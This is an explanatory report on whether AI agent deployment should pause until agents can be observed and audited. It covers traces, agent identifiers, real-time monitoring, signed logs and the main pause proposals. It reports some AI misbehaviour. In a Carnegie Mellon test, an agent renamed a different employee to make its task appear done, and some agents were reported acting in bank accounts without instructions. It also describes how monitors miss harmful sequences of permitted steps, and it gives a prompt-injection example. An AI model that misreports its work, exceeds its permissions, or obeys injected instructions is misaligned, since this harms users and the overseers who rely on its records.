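# Whether to pause AI agent deployment until agents can be observed and audited, or to build the means alongside deployment

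## What it means to observe an AI agent, and what a pause would wait for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, through tools, accounts or other software, with limited human direction. Many agents are built on a large language model, the same kind of model that runs a chatbot. Developers add scaffolding (prompts, memory, planning routines and connections to outside services) so that the agent can do things like book a flight, edit a database or pay an invoice. Deployment means putting an agent to real work, for customers or inside an organisation, and does not include training or testing the model.

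Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) say in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that firms in banking, healthcare and other fields are deploying agents in critical functions without a mature way to monitor them at scale. They and others find that these firms lack observability, the ability to reconstruct from records what an agent did, on whose authority and with what effect. People who accept that diagnosis disagree about the remedy. Some want a deployment pause, which would hold back some or all uses of agents until a stated condition is met. Others favour parallel development, in which firms build observability while agents are in use and nobody requires it to mature first. Conditional deployment, a middle option, would allow each use of an agent only to the degree that people can observe and reverse it.

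### Why an agent's failures travel

A chatbot hands its output to a person, who decides what to do with it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents interact directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking website, while chatbots interact only with their users. It also distinguishes agents from conventional software, which cannot adapt to a vague instruction. The vagueness matters for observation because an engineer can read an ordinary program and know in advance which steps it will take, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it runs. Official definitions also rest on autonomy. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* refers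 to systems that autonomously reason, plan, make decisions and take actions. The shift towards acting is recent. Srikumar and Nguyen put the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or execute transactions, at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

A chatbot's wrong answer stays on the screen until somebody relies on it, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices. Meanwhile, other systems take in the agent's output as ordinary input. Microsoft's security guidance for developers describes an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page containing hidden instructions and passes the text back as trusted material. The email agent, now under an attacker's influence, forwards sensitive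 documents to outsiders. The usual measures of software health (uptime, response time, error rate) stay normal throughout, so no alarm goes off.

Such a chain can also extend beyond the organisation where it began. If one firm's agent passes infectious code to another firm's, the first firm will not see the effect. Agents can also start further agents for parts of a task, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no way to tell when an agent had done this. Detection lag, the time from when a failure starts until someone who can stop it discovers it, therefore depends partly on who holds which records.

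### Four layers, and one application at a bank

Srikumar and Nguyen use the case of a bank whose agents handle client onboarding by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work*, from the consultancy BCG, describes an onboarding agent that evaluates fraud signals, credit bureau data, and the results of identity checks and sanctions screening, and uses them to produce a risk summary with a confidence assessment.

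Suppose such an agent processes a woman's application, retrieves the credit file of someone else with the same name, and rates her a poor risk. The bank turns her down, and six weeks later she complains. The bank, the credit bureau and a regulator each need different information, and no single kind of record will provide all of it.

The sorting of these records into types goes back to "Visibility into AI Agents" (2024), which defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. It proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" (2025), which shares several authors with it, placed these measures in a larger class called agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape its dealings with the world. Such infrastructure has three functions. Attribution ties actions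 and properties to particular agents, their users or other parties. Interaction covers how agents deal with services, with one another and with the people who oversee them. Response means detecting and remedying harmful actions, for example through incident reports or rollbacks that undo what an agent did.

For the rejected applicant, the bank would begin with the trace, the ordered record of one agent task's model calls, tool calls, data read and actions taken. An investigator can use it to establish what happened and in what order if the entries are detailed enough. Suppose an entry records that the agent queried the credit bureau but omits the name and birth date it sent and the file it received. In the terms of *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), that entry covers the action but does not make it recoverable. The paper measures coverage as the share of relevant actions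 that appear in the record, and recoverability as the share of required fields that survive for each action. A trace can also omit context. In one of the paper's examples, the log records that an email was sent, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that the agent had then tried again with altered text.

Gaps of this kind can make it impossible to check whether an agent followed a rule. Consider a rule π, such as "no adverse rating unless the birth date on the credit file matches the application". Checking it requires certain recorded fields. If one of those fields is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥ (undecidable) for the record L, which means nobody can show from the record whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result. But it means that a bank can log millions of events and still be unable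 to answer the applicant's complaint, because someone left one column out of the log's design.

Whoever runs the agent, which may be the bank or a supplier, normally holds the trace, but the trace is rarely complete. The credit bureau and the identity-checking firm each keep their own log of the request, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that these parties do not share their data.

The bureau has to decide whether to honour a request for a credit file without seeing the bank's trace. For that it needs an agent identifier, a credential that tells other parties that an agent is acting, which agent it is, and who is responsible for it. The party that runs the agent attaches the identifier to outgoing requests. In the fuller design of Chan and colleagues, the identifier belongs to an instance, meaning one running copy of the agent with its own user, history and tools, since two copies of the same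 model can behave differently. Identity binding then authenticates a person or company and links that identity to the instance. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it when there is cause, much as internet providers share subscriber details in a criminal investigation.

Banks and bureaus already use login tokens and access keys, which identify an account at one service. These cannot connect an agent's activity across several services, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. A common identifier could do both, and an investigator could use it to match the bank's record of the mistaken query to the bureau's. But thieves can steal identifiers, and leaked activity records would show attackers which agents are worth attacking.

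Real-time monitoring might have prevented the applicant's rejection, which neither the trace nor the identifier could have done. It means checking an agent's activity while it runs, with the power to alert someone or stop the agent, so it is the layer that helps decide whether a task should continue. Here a monitor could compare the two birth dates and hold the application for a human to review. The bank or its supplier would run it, though the bureau could also monitor its own end, for instance for a surge in requests. Monitoring does not require anyone to keep a log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes an abusive text message on arrival, as distinct from an archive of the chat. They report that some cloud providers already offer business customers a service with live abuse monitoring and no stored logs. A bank with good monitoring could therefore have no records to investigate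 six weeks later.

Monitoring has the reverse weakness, because it catches only what someone can recognise as it happens. It works well for detecting departures from an agent's normal pattern and breaches of clear rules, such as limits on tools or bans on sending out sensitive data. If the onboarding agent rated applicants from one district slightly too harshly, no single run would look wrong, and the skew would appear only when someone compared many stored traces. According to the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, how much monitoring a use needs depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memory between sessions. The onboarding agent handles sensitive financial data, so the stakes are high, and only some of its actions can be reversed.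 The bank can reopen a rejected application, but it cannot recall a credit file that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

All of this evidence so far comes from parties with an interest in the outcome. A regulator has little reason to take the bank's trace on trust, since the bank could have edited it after the complaint. The last layer deals with that. An attestation is a signed statement, checkable by others, that a fact about an agent or its action is true. An independent audit is an examination of records and controls by someone who neither built nor runs the agent. Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records in four steps:

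- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects what each one contains.
- Level 2: each entry carries a digital fingerprint (a hash) that links it to its neighbours, so that a change to one entry invalidates the links after it.
- Level 3: digital signatures on entries or batches let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

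A signature proves only that nobody has altered the entry since signing. To find out whether the entry was true when the system wrote it, and whether the system wrote down everything, the regulator still needs an auditor with access to the controls themselves. The same paper says a defensible audit must deliver a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding of compliance or violation, r is the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ is the guarantee of integrity. If any part is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. For the rejected applicant, s and c come from the trace, r comes from the trace and the identifier together, and σ comes from the signatures.

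Attestations can also describe the agent in advance, including which tools it can reach, how much autonomy it has, and how it treats confidential data. Chan and colleagues compare them to the certificates browsers use to check who owns a website. But audits are only useful if the auditors are independent and diligent. Chan and colleagues warn that TRUSTe, a firm that certified website privacy policies, often did not check them, and one study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

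### Explanation and restriction

Observing an agent's actions is different from explaining its reasoning. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility from explainability, which concerns whether one can understand why a system generated a particular output. A complete trace of the onboarding task would show that the agent read the wrong credit file and then gave a poor rating, but it would not prove that the file caused the rating. An investigator can often make a fair inference, or run the task again with the right file. But a reviewer who must decide whether a rating was defensible or discriminatory may need more than any record of actions can provide. Some models write out intermediate reasoning, and some proposals would have firms monitor that text as well, which blurs the distinction somewhat. The text is still part of the trace, though, and may or may not reflect what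 drove the decision.

Restricting an agent is different from monitoring it. A bank can run its agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no route to outside systems, or deny it the ability to send email. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that such limits don't replace monitoring, because firms have to predict a failure to set a limit against it, and monitoring is meant for the failures they can't predict. The same software can do both. A checkpoint can examine every tool call before it runs, decide whether to block it, and write a signed record either way. But a bank can also have one without the other, such as a tightly confined agent that leaves no usable record or a fully recorded agent with unrestricted access to the bank's systems.

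### What "pause" and "until it exists" can mean

A call to pause AI may concern training, release or use. If developers stopped training new models, the bank's onboarding agent could keep running on its existing model. If they withheld new models from release, outside customers would have to wait, but the developers' own staff could still use agents built on those models. The 2024 paper counts an agent as deployed whether it is used by the public, selected customers or only the organisation that developed it. A pause on particular uses would apply to whoever operates the agent. The bank, for example, might let its agent summarise applications but not rate them. Only a pause on release or use is a deployment pause in the sense defined above, and a pause on release counts only in part if internal use continues.

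Official advice so far has leaned towards restricting particular uses of agents. In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance advising organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. In the full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the agencies also ask organisations to establish ongoing visibility and assurance, and to consider whether a lower-risk solution would do the job. The guidance sets a condition on how organisations deploy agents, but does not tell them to stop. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, according to the law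 firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

The phrase "until it exists" is at least as ambiguous. On the least demanding reading, it means that a tool is available and the operator has installed it. Microsoft, which sells such tools, wants observability to be a release requirement for each system. It suggests that a system may not be ready for production if its operator cannot reconstruct an agent run from logs and traces. A bank could meet that requirement on its own before launching an agent.

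On a second reading, a pause would wait for an agreed standard, such as the common trace format that Srikumar and Nguyen call for, so that records from the bank and the bureau fit together. Many firms would have to agree on the standard and then put it into use. On a stricter reading, the infrastructure exists only once it covers most deployments. When Srikumar and Nguyen say that monitoring does not exist "in any mature form", they mean for the volume and complexity at which firms are deploying agents. Maturity is then a ratio of monitoring capacity to deployment. Even as the tools improve, it can fall if deployment grows faster, whereas a pause would raise it by holding deployment still.

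The strictest reading requires outsiders to have verified that the infrastructure works. The formal definition of auditability from Nian and colleagues is useful here because it sets no absolute threshold. A run is auditable relative to a given set of rules, a given record, and minimum scores that somebody has chosen for that deployment. Two people can agree on every measurement of the same onboarding agent and still disagree about whether it is ready, because one set higher minimum scores.

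The layers also differ in how much they depend on other organisations. Live oversight and rollback help the first bank that installs them, even if no other bank does. Agent identifiers are of little use until the organisations an agent deals with can recognise them. If a pause on the riskiest uses lasted until each operator could reconstruct its own agent's runs, it could therefore end for one bank within a single project. If it instead lasted until most credit bureaus, identity-checking firms and banks recognised one another's agents and outsiders had checked the arrangement, no bank could end it alone, however good its logs.

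## How much of the infrastructure exists today

A bank that wants to record and check what its agents do can already buy software to do so. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) describes a quickly growing market of proprietary and open-source monitoring tools. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and on three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants wanted trusted standards for choosing and using such tools, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial ones. NIST published the report in March 2026 but ran the workshops in April and May 2025, so some of the complaints may be out of date. The report also collects the difficulties that practitioners mention without being able to show how common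 each one is.

### Traces without an agreed format

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for data about running software, is developing a candidate for the shared trace format. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give standard names to steps such as creating an agent, invoking it or executing a tool, and to details such as which model the agent called. In April 2026 the project still labelled these conventions "Development", meaning that names and fields could change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project moved them to a separate repository in June. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there on 21 August. Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, a company whose products export data through OpenTelemetry, so had little reason to understate the format's maturity.

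Adopting the format also takes ongoing work. OpenTelemetry (2026) wrote in a November blog post that, for each framework developers use to build agents, somebody has to find where recording code can attach, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes.

Even a finished format would not guarantee a record that an auditor can use. The only details the draft requires for every invocation of an agent are the name of the operation and the provider of the model. Recording the messages themselves is optional because they often contain personal or business data. The bank's trace for the rejected loan applicant could therefore follow the format exactly and still leave out the text that shows whose credit file the agent requested. What gets recorded also depends on where the recording software runs. Wang points out that software at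 a gateway, the point through which a firm routes its calls to models, captures only the traffic that passes through it. The agent's planning and its use of local tools need separate recording.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025, and records 45 features of each, based on public documents and demonstrations. Ten gave users a detailed trace of actions along with the model's visible reasoning, and six gave a summary of the reasoning without the tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user hit a usage limit. For many products aimed at businesses, the researchers could not tell whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

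These counts measure disclosure, and a supplier may keep fuller logs than it discloses. The index also leaves out agents that companies build for their own use. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. Still, a bank choosing an agent from public documents would face the same gaps.

Surveys by companies that sell monitoring software are weaker evidence. The seller benefits if the survey shows potential customers a worrying gap in monitoring or competitors rushing to close it, and the respondents are often people already interested in the product. Respondents also assess their own firms, and their answers can't be checked against the firms' logs through a questionnaire. One manager who reports "full observability" may mean a dashboard of uptime and error rates, while another means a trace of every tool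 call. Staufer and colleagues similarly caution that reports of agent adoption are prone to conflicts of interest and hype, citing a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

### Whether a record would survive an audit

Nian and colleagues require more than the existence of a record. They base the five parts of their audit verdict on five conditions, which they call the dimensions of auditability: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage (whether the record includes retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs between agents), policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

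A comparison of existing safety tests, runtime filters, observability tools and audit frameworks found none that met all five conditions. Only two approaches offered any protection against undetected tampering. Lifecycle coverage was also weak, and it is hard to measure because a trace may lack an approval step either because nobody approved the action or because the software did not log the approval.

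The paper sorts the remedies by when they operate. *Detect* mechanisms inspect an agent's code and settings before deployment, *enforce* mechanisms check and record each action as the agent attempts it, and *recover* mechanisms reconstruct events afterwards from surviving evidence. A firm needs all three, because code inspection cannot show how the agent will behave, a checkpoint covers only the calls routed through it, and an investigator cannot recover data that nobody recorded. The researchers tried out one tool of each kind.

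Nian and colleagues looked for security weaknesses in agent code with Agent Audit, a scanner with 57 rules. An archived scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, of which the scanner rated 269 critical. Tool misuse accounted for 64% of the findings, mostly tools that accept the model's input without validating it. These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability. Nian and colleagues reason that a system that does not validate its tools' inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records of what the tools did. That is plausible, but only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and the sample included no commercial deployment.

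The enforcement test gives more direct evidence. Aegis is a program that intercepts a model's tool calls before they run. It extracts the text of each request, scans it for signs of risk and compares it with the operator's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a set that the researchers had assembled and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also wrote signed, hash-linked records, which reach the highest level on the paper's integrity scale.

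Speed therefore gives a bank little reason to refuse tamper-evident logging. It is less clear how well such a checkpoint would stop real attackers. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, and attackers who know the filter will look for ways around it. The records also identify the component that made a call more reliably than they identify the chain of people and agents behind it.

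One method for tracing text to the agent that wrote it works somewhat like a watermark. While each agent writes, software nudges its choice of words into a statistical pattern tied to a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage, even if the logs are gone. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens (small units of text) to the right agent. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%. An operator has to install the method before anything goes wrong. It can help establish authorship, but it cannot repair an altered log or show whether an agent broke a rule.

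Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves, and they call for independent replication. They have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system, from its code to a final verdict. Their evidence supports the claim that the main parts can be built, at least for rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". They leave open questions of a different kind, such as whether an agent treated an applicant fairly.

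### Identifiers that few agents carry

Identifiers are further behind. Rao and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the use of agent identifiers was "not yet standardized or mature". In the index, 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published stable network addresses and a stable user-agent string, the label software sends to identify itself to a website. Six used labels resembling Chrome's and addresses like those of home or local users, so a website would have trouble telling them from a person.

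Only one product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website use a public key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. The method, HTTP Message Signatures, is an existing web standard that developers of other agents could also adopt. However, a credit bureau that receives a signed request can tell only which product sent it, and still needs to know which bank's agent is asking and who is responsible for it.

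Some developers also have a commercial reason to avoid identifying their agents, because websites can block agents they recognise. The company behind Browser Use, one of the indexed agents, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. By contrast, 20 of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a shared method for connecting agents to tools, which suggests that developers can converge on a protocol when it makes their own products more useful.

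Within a single firm, a further problem is to keep track of authority as one agent hands work to another. According to Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, existing access-control software typically looks only at the most recent caller and loses the rest of the chain. Tallam proposes to carry the whole chain along and to give the last agent only the permissions that every link shares. If *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the sets of permissions held by the links, the agent's authority is

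*A* = *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ,

minus any permission that has expired. Suppose a loan officer may read credit files and send letters, and the agent she instructs may read credit files and search sanctions lists. A sub-agent working for both could then read credit files and do nothing else. In Tallam's reference implementation this rule held in every trial, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. Tallam, who works at the software company Kamiwaza, leaves a test with live agents to future work.

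Rao and colleagues mention another proposal, which would add agent-specific credentials to OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a user authorise one application to act on their account at another. Nian and colleagues object that such delegation credentials cover only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run. The bank would still need a trace to find out what the agent did with its permission.

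### What it costs to watch

Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to store and process every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents during client onboarding, though they give no cost estimate. They advise logging selectively and watching high-stakes uses more closely, and they cite network security, where engineers may record one packet in every thousand. Sampling like this can reveal patterns in traffic, but if a rejected applicant complained, the trace of that application would probably not have been kept. A bank that has to answer such complaints would need to keep the essential fields of every run and could cut back only on the rest.

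Some of the missing information is unavailable at any price because other firms hold it. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot lawfully share without consent, and that confidentiality promises to business customers can also block sharing. Even inside one organisation, agents often run on many machines at once, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all of them at the same instant. Nian and colleagues consider it an open research problem how several firms, each holding part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict.

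Live checking uses computing power each time an agent acts. The best-known figures concern Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", AI filters that look for policy violations in a model's output as it appears. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut their computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the expensive analysis for the small share that the light check flags. If the light check costs *a*, the full check costs *b* and the light check flags a fraction *f* of the traffic, the total is

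cost = *a* + *f* × *b*.

If the full check still added 23% overhead, the light check could pass on no more than about 4% of traffic to keep the total at 1%, even if the light check added none. The saving therefore depends on most traffic being harmless and on the light check classifying it correctly.

The full check never examines what the light check lets through, so if the light check misses one violation in ten, the whole system can catch at most 90%, however good the full check is. Agents make the light check harder to design, because steps that are each permitted may cause harm in combination. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and later in the same session sends a message outside the company. A filter that looks at one action at a time could pass both. The 1% figure comes from checking a model's output for policy violations, and a bank should not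 assume that it could monitor whole agent tasks with as little overhead.

Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring the agents it uses internally. It expects that containing and overseeing them will require increasingly costly measures, so what counts as mature monitoring will keep changing.

Monitoring remains expensive even when the software is cheap, because people must review what it flags. At the false-alarm rate in the Aegis test, a bank whose agents made 50,000 harmless tool calls a day would see about 600 wrongly stopped. If each took five minutes to review, staff would spend 50 hours a day on harmless calls alone. Real rates will vary with the rules and the task. Srikumar and Nguyen add that the reviewer of a flagged loan decision must know lending well enough to tell a defensible judgment from a discriminatory one. They also cite a 71% burnout rate among analysts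 in cybersecurity operations centres, who already face thousands of alerts a day. An operator can raise the alarm threshold to reduce its reviewers' workload, but it then risks missing more failures.

### Who checks from outside

Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of the 30 products: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information about such testing for 23. Only four products had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. An agent's tools, memory and permissions can create risks that testing the model alone would miss.

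Compliance certificates are more common. All but five products documented at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which deal with how a company manages security and data. Such a certificate may be useful to a bank's purchasing department, but it does not show that an agent's traces are complete. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, says an outside firm tested its system by trying to break in, but it publishes neither the methods nor the results.

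Third-party testing also usually happens before release, whereas a regulator would want an independent audit of an agent's records and controls while it is in use. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' monitoring of themselves. Attestations that might reassure an outsider are technically feasible, as the signed records in the Aegis test show.

The evidence in the table runs from the end of 2025, for the product counts, to August 2026, for the trace format.

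| Layer | Available | Standardised | Widely used | Independently verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | Yes, from commercial and open-source suppliers | In draft; Wang found no official release in August 2026 | In part: 10 of 30 products showed users detailed traces | Little evidence; Nian and colleagues tested their own tools |
| Agent identifiers | In part: signed requests work, but do not name the responsible party | No agent standard in March 2026, according to Rao and colleagues; a general web standard covers signatures | No: 7 of 30 products published stable labels and addresses, and 1 signed its requests | Websites can verify the signatures of one product |
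| Real-time monitoring | Yes for clear rules; less so for harmful sequences of permitted steps | No trusted common standard | Unclear: 12 of 30 products offered none, or only usage-limit notices | Little evidence; the main performance figures come from the tools' developers |
| Attestation and independent audit | In part: signed logs work in tests, but Nian and colleagues have yet to run a complete audit | General security certificates only | No: Staufer and colleagues found third-party testing for 3 of 30 products | Rarely open to checking, since few developers publish methods and results |

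## The case for waiting

Despite such wide gaps, few people call for keeping agents out of service until the records, identifiers and checks are ready. Most public calls for a pause concern the development of more powerful models, and the people who would hold back deployment usually set some other condition for resuming it.

### Who wants to wait, and for what

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose building one kind of agent in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank agents by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks a tool and its inputs, or decides whether to continue. At the top level, the model writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance. The researchers object only to this "fully autonomous"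 level, so the bank's onboarding agent, which chooses among tools the bank has given it, would be acceptable in principle. They propose something closer to a permanent ban than a pause, since they want humans to keep some control over any future system too. They ask for ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, but better records alone would not remove their objection. Coding agents that write and run their own programs have since become ordinary products, and whether the objection covers them depends on what counts as a limit set in advance.

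Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, objects to how companies are deploying AI agents. She warned about agents' access to personal data at the SXSW festival in March 2025, according to the OECD's *Signal President Warns of Agentic AI Privacy Risks* (2025). Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025) reported that in November she called the way companies were building agents into operating systems "very reckless". She and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy, gave the full argument in a December conference talk, *AI Agent, AI Spy*. They argued that an agent that can read the screen can read an encrypted message once the phone has decrypted it, so Signal can no longer promise its users privacy.

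According to the transcript in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, the speakers asked operating system makers to "stop reckless deployment" and "press pause". They also wanted agents kept out of every app whose developer had not opted in, and a live log of the agent's actions that an ordinary user could understand. The log is a demand for observability, but they presented it as one of three emergency measures, not as the condition for resuming deployment. Whittaker said none of the three would solve the underlying problem, which is that an agent works better the more private data it can reach.

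In October 2026 Axios reported that AI agents were operating inside customer accounts at major US banks, in some cases apparently without the customer's instructions. Senator Bernie Sanders responded with "Pause AI NOW!", according to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*. He was responding to deployed agents, but the pause he has proposed applies to frontier development. Earlier that month he had demanded that Congress pause "advanced AI development", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*. His bill with Representative Greg Casar would do so until guidelines are in place, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That pause would not stop the agents already operating in bank accounts. The incident is also less certain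 than Sanders's response implies. The Axios report did not establish that anyone had lost money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, according to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*.

A joint statement of 29 September 2026 covers both development and deployment. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of signatories, and a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed it published the text in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling "frontier AI", which they define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. (Their separate demand to governments mentions development, financing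 and sale, but leaves out deployment.) They set five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

- independent certification before release, with regulators able to see the systems and information they need;
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests;
- human rights and environmental checks, backed by civil and criminal liability;
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control;
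- strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The first two conditions would make AI companies easier to observe. But regulators could certify a model before its release and still have no record of what a bank's agent later did with it.

Banks come closest to asking for a delay to deployment specifically. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, says that risk management for agents is not "sufficiently developed" and that they should not yet have access to financial accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Its main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Bank of America is restricting agents until it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants customers to be able to trace money that an agent has moved, according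 to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. In a letter quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, two trade groups ask for guides that would help a bank determine which system is acting, what it may do and what records exist. Those three things fairly describe observability, though the guides would be voluntary.

These positions cover only outside agents in customer accounts. The banks also have money at stake, because an agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay more. The Paypers cites an estimate that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

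None of these groups makes observability itself the condition for resuming. The strongest argument for that condition has to be assembled from points that they and others have made. The argument is that unseen failures multiply with the number of agents, that nobody can audit records that were never kept, and that adding record-keeping to existing systems is expensive. Deployers also do not bear all the harm they cause, and a firm has less reason to finish the monitoring once its agents bring in money.

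### Hidden failures multiply

A clerk who misreads a credit file makes one mistake, and the clerk at the next desk may not repeat it. Copies of one agent share the same fault. If *N* agents each do *k* tasks a day, and a fraction *q* of those tasks fail without anyone noticing, the number of hidden failures per day is

λ = *N* × *k* × *q*.

Suppose a bank runs 100 agents that each do 50 tasks a day, with one hidden failure per 1,000 tasks. The bank would accumulate five hidden failures a day, or 210 over the six weeks that the rejected loan applicant took to complain. With 1,000 agents, it would accumulate 2,100 in the same period.

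Whittaker adds that errors compound within a task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 30-step task about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, and agents have improved a great deal since she gave the talk. A low completion rate is also weak evidence of hidden failures, because a traveller whose agent fails to book the train will notice. Another of her examples, from a Carnegie Mellon test in a simulated company, is more relevant to hidden failures. An agent could not find the employee it was supposed to message, so it tried to rename a different employee to match. Anyone who looked up the name after such a change would find an apparently valid entry.

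The best objection is that running more agents also exposes a fault sooner. If each victim has a chance *d* of recognising and reporting the failure, the bank can expect about 1/*d* failures up to and including the first one reported, however many agents it runs. If *d* is 1%, that is 100 failures. The 100 agents would produce them in 20 days and the 1,000 agents in two.

Someone who favours waiting can accept this and point to the failures that continue while the victim works out what happened, complains and waits for a repair. If that takes *R* days, the expected total is roughly

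1/*d* + λ × *R*,

and the second term still grows with the number of agents. With *R* at six weeks, the total comes to about 310 failures for 100 agents and 2,200 for 1,000. The first term can be very large too. An applicant who received a slightly harsh rating because of her district has almost no chance of recognising it, so *d* is close to zero. The argument from numbers therefore holds best for harms that victims cannot see. It supports a cap on the number of agents as much as a complete halt, since 100 agents do much less hidden damage than 1,000.

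### Nobody can audit a record that was never made

If the bank adds the missing birth-date field to its log today, it can check tomorrow's applications but not last month's. The district skew would take even longer to find, because the bank would first have to collect comparable traces.

A sceptic could reply that evidence usually survives elsewhere. The credit bureau has its own log, if it is free to share it, and the bank has the rejection letter. A sceptic could add that banks employ human loan officers who don't record every step of their reasoning. But a manager can question an officer about a decision weeks later. An agent may by then run on a different model, and its account of an old decision would be new text rather than a memory.

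A harder objection, which comes from people who themselves favour waiting, is that detailed records create risks of their own. The Signal speakers' main example of a dangerous product is Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns the text into a searchable database. It is dangerous because its record is so complete. Mitchell and colleagues likewise warn that recording and comparing an agent's interactions brings risks of surveillance. Whittaker proposes logging what the agent does instead of everything the user sees, for example that it read a certain file or sent a login token to a certain server. That may be enough for a user who wants to know whether an agent has gone through her messages, but it would not settle the loan applicant's complaint, which depends on the contents of the credit file.

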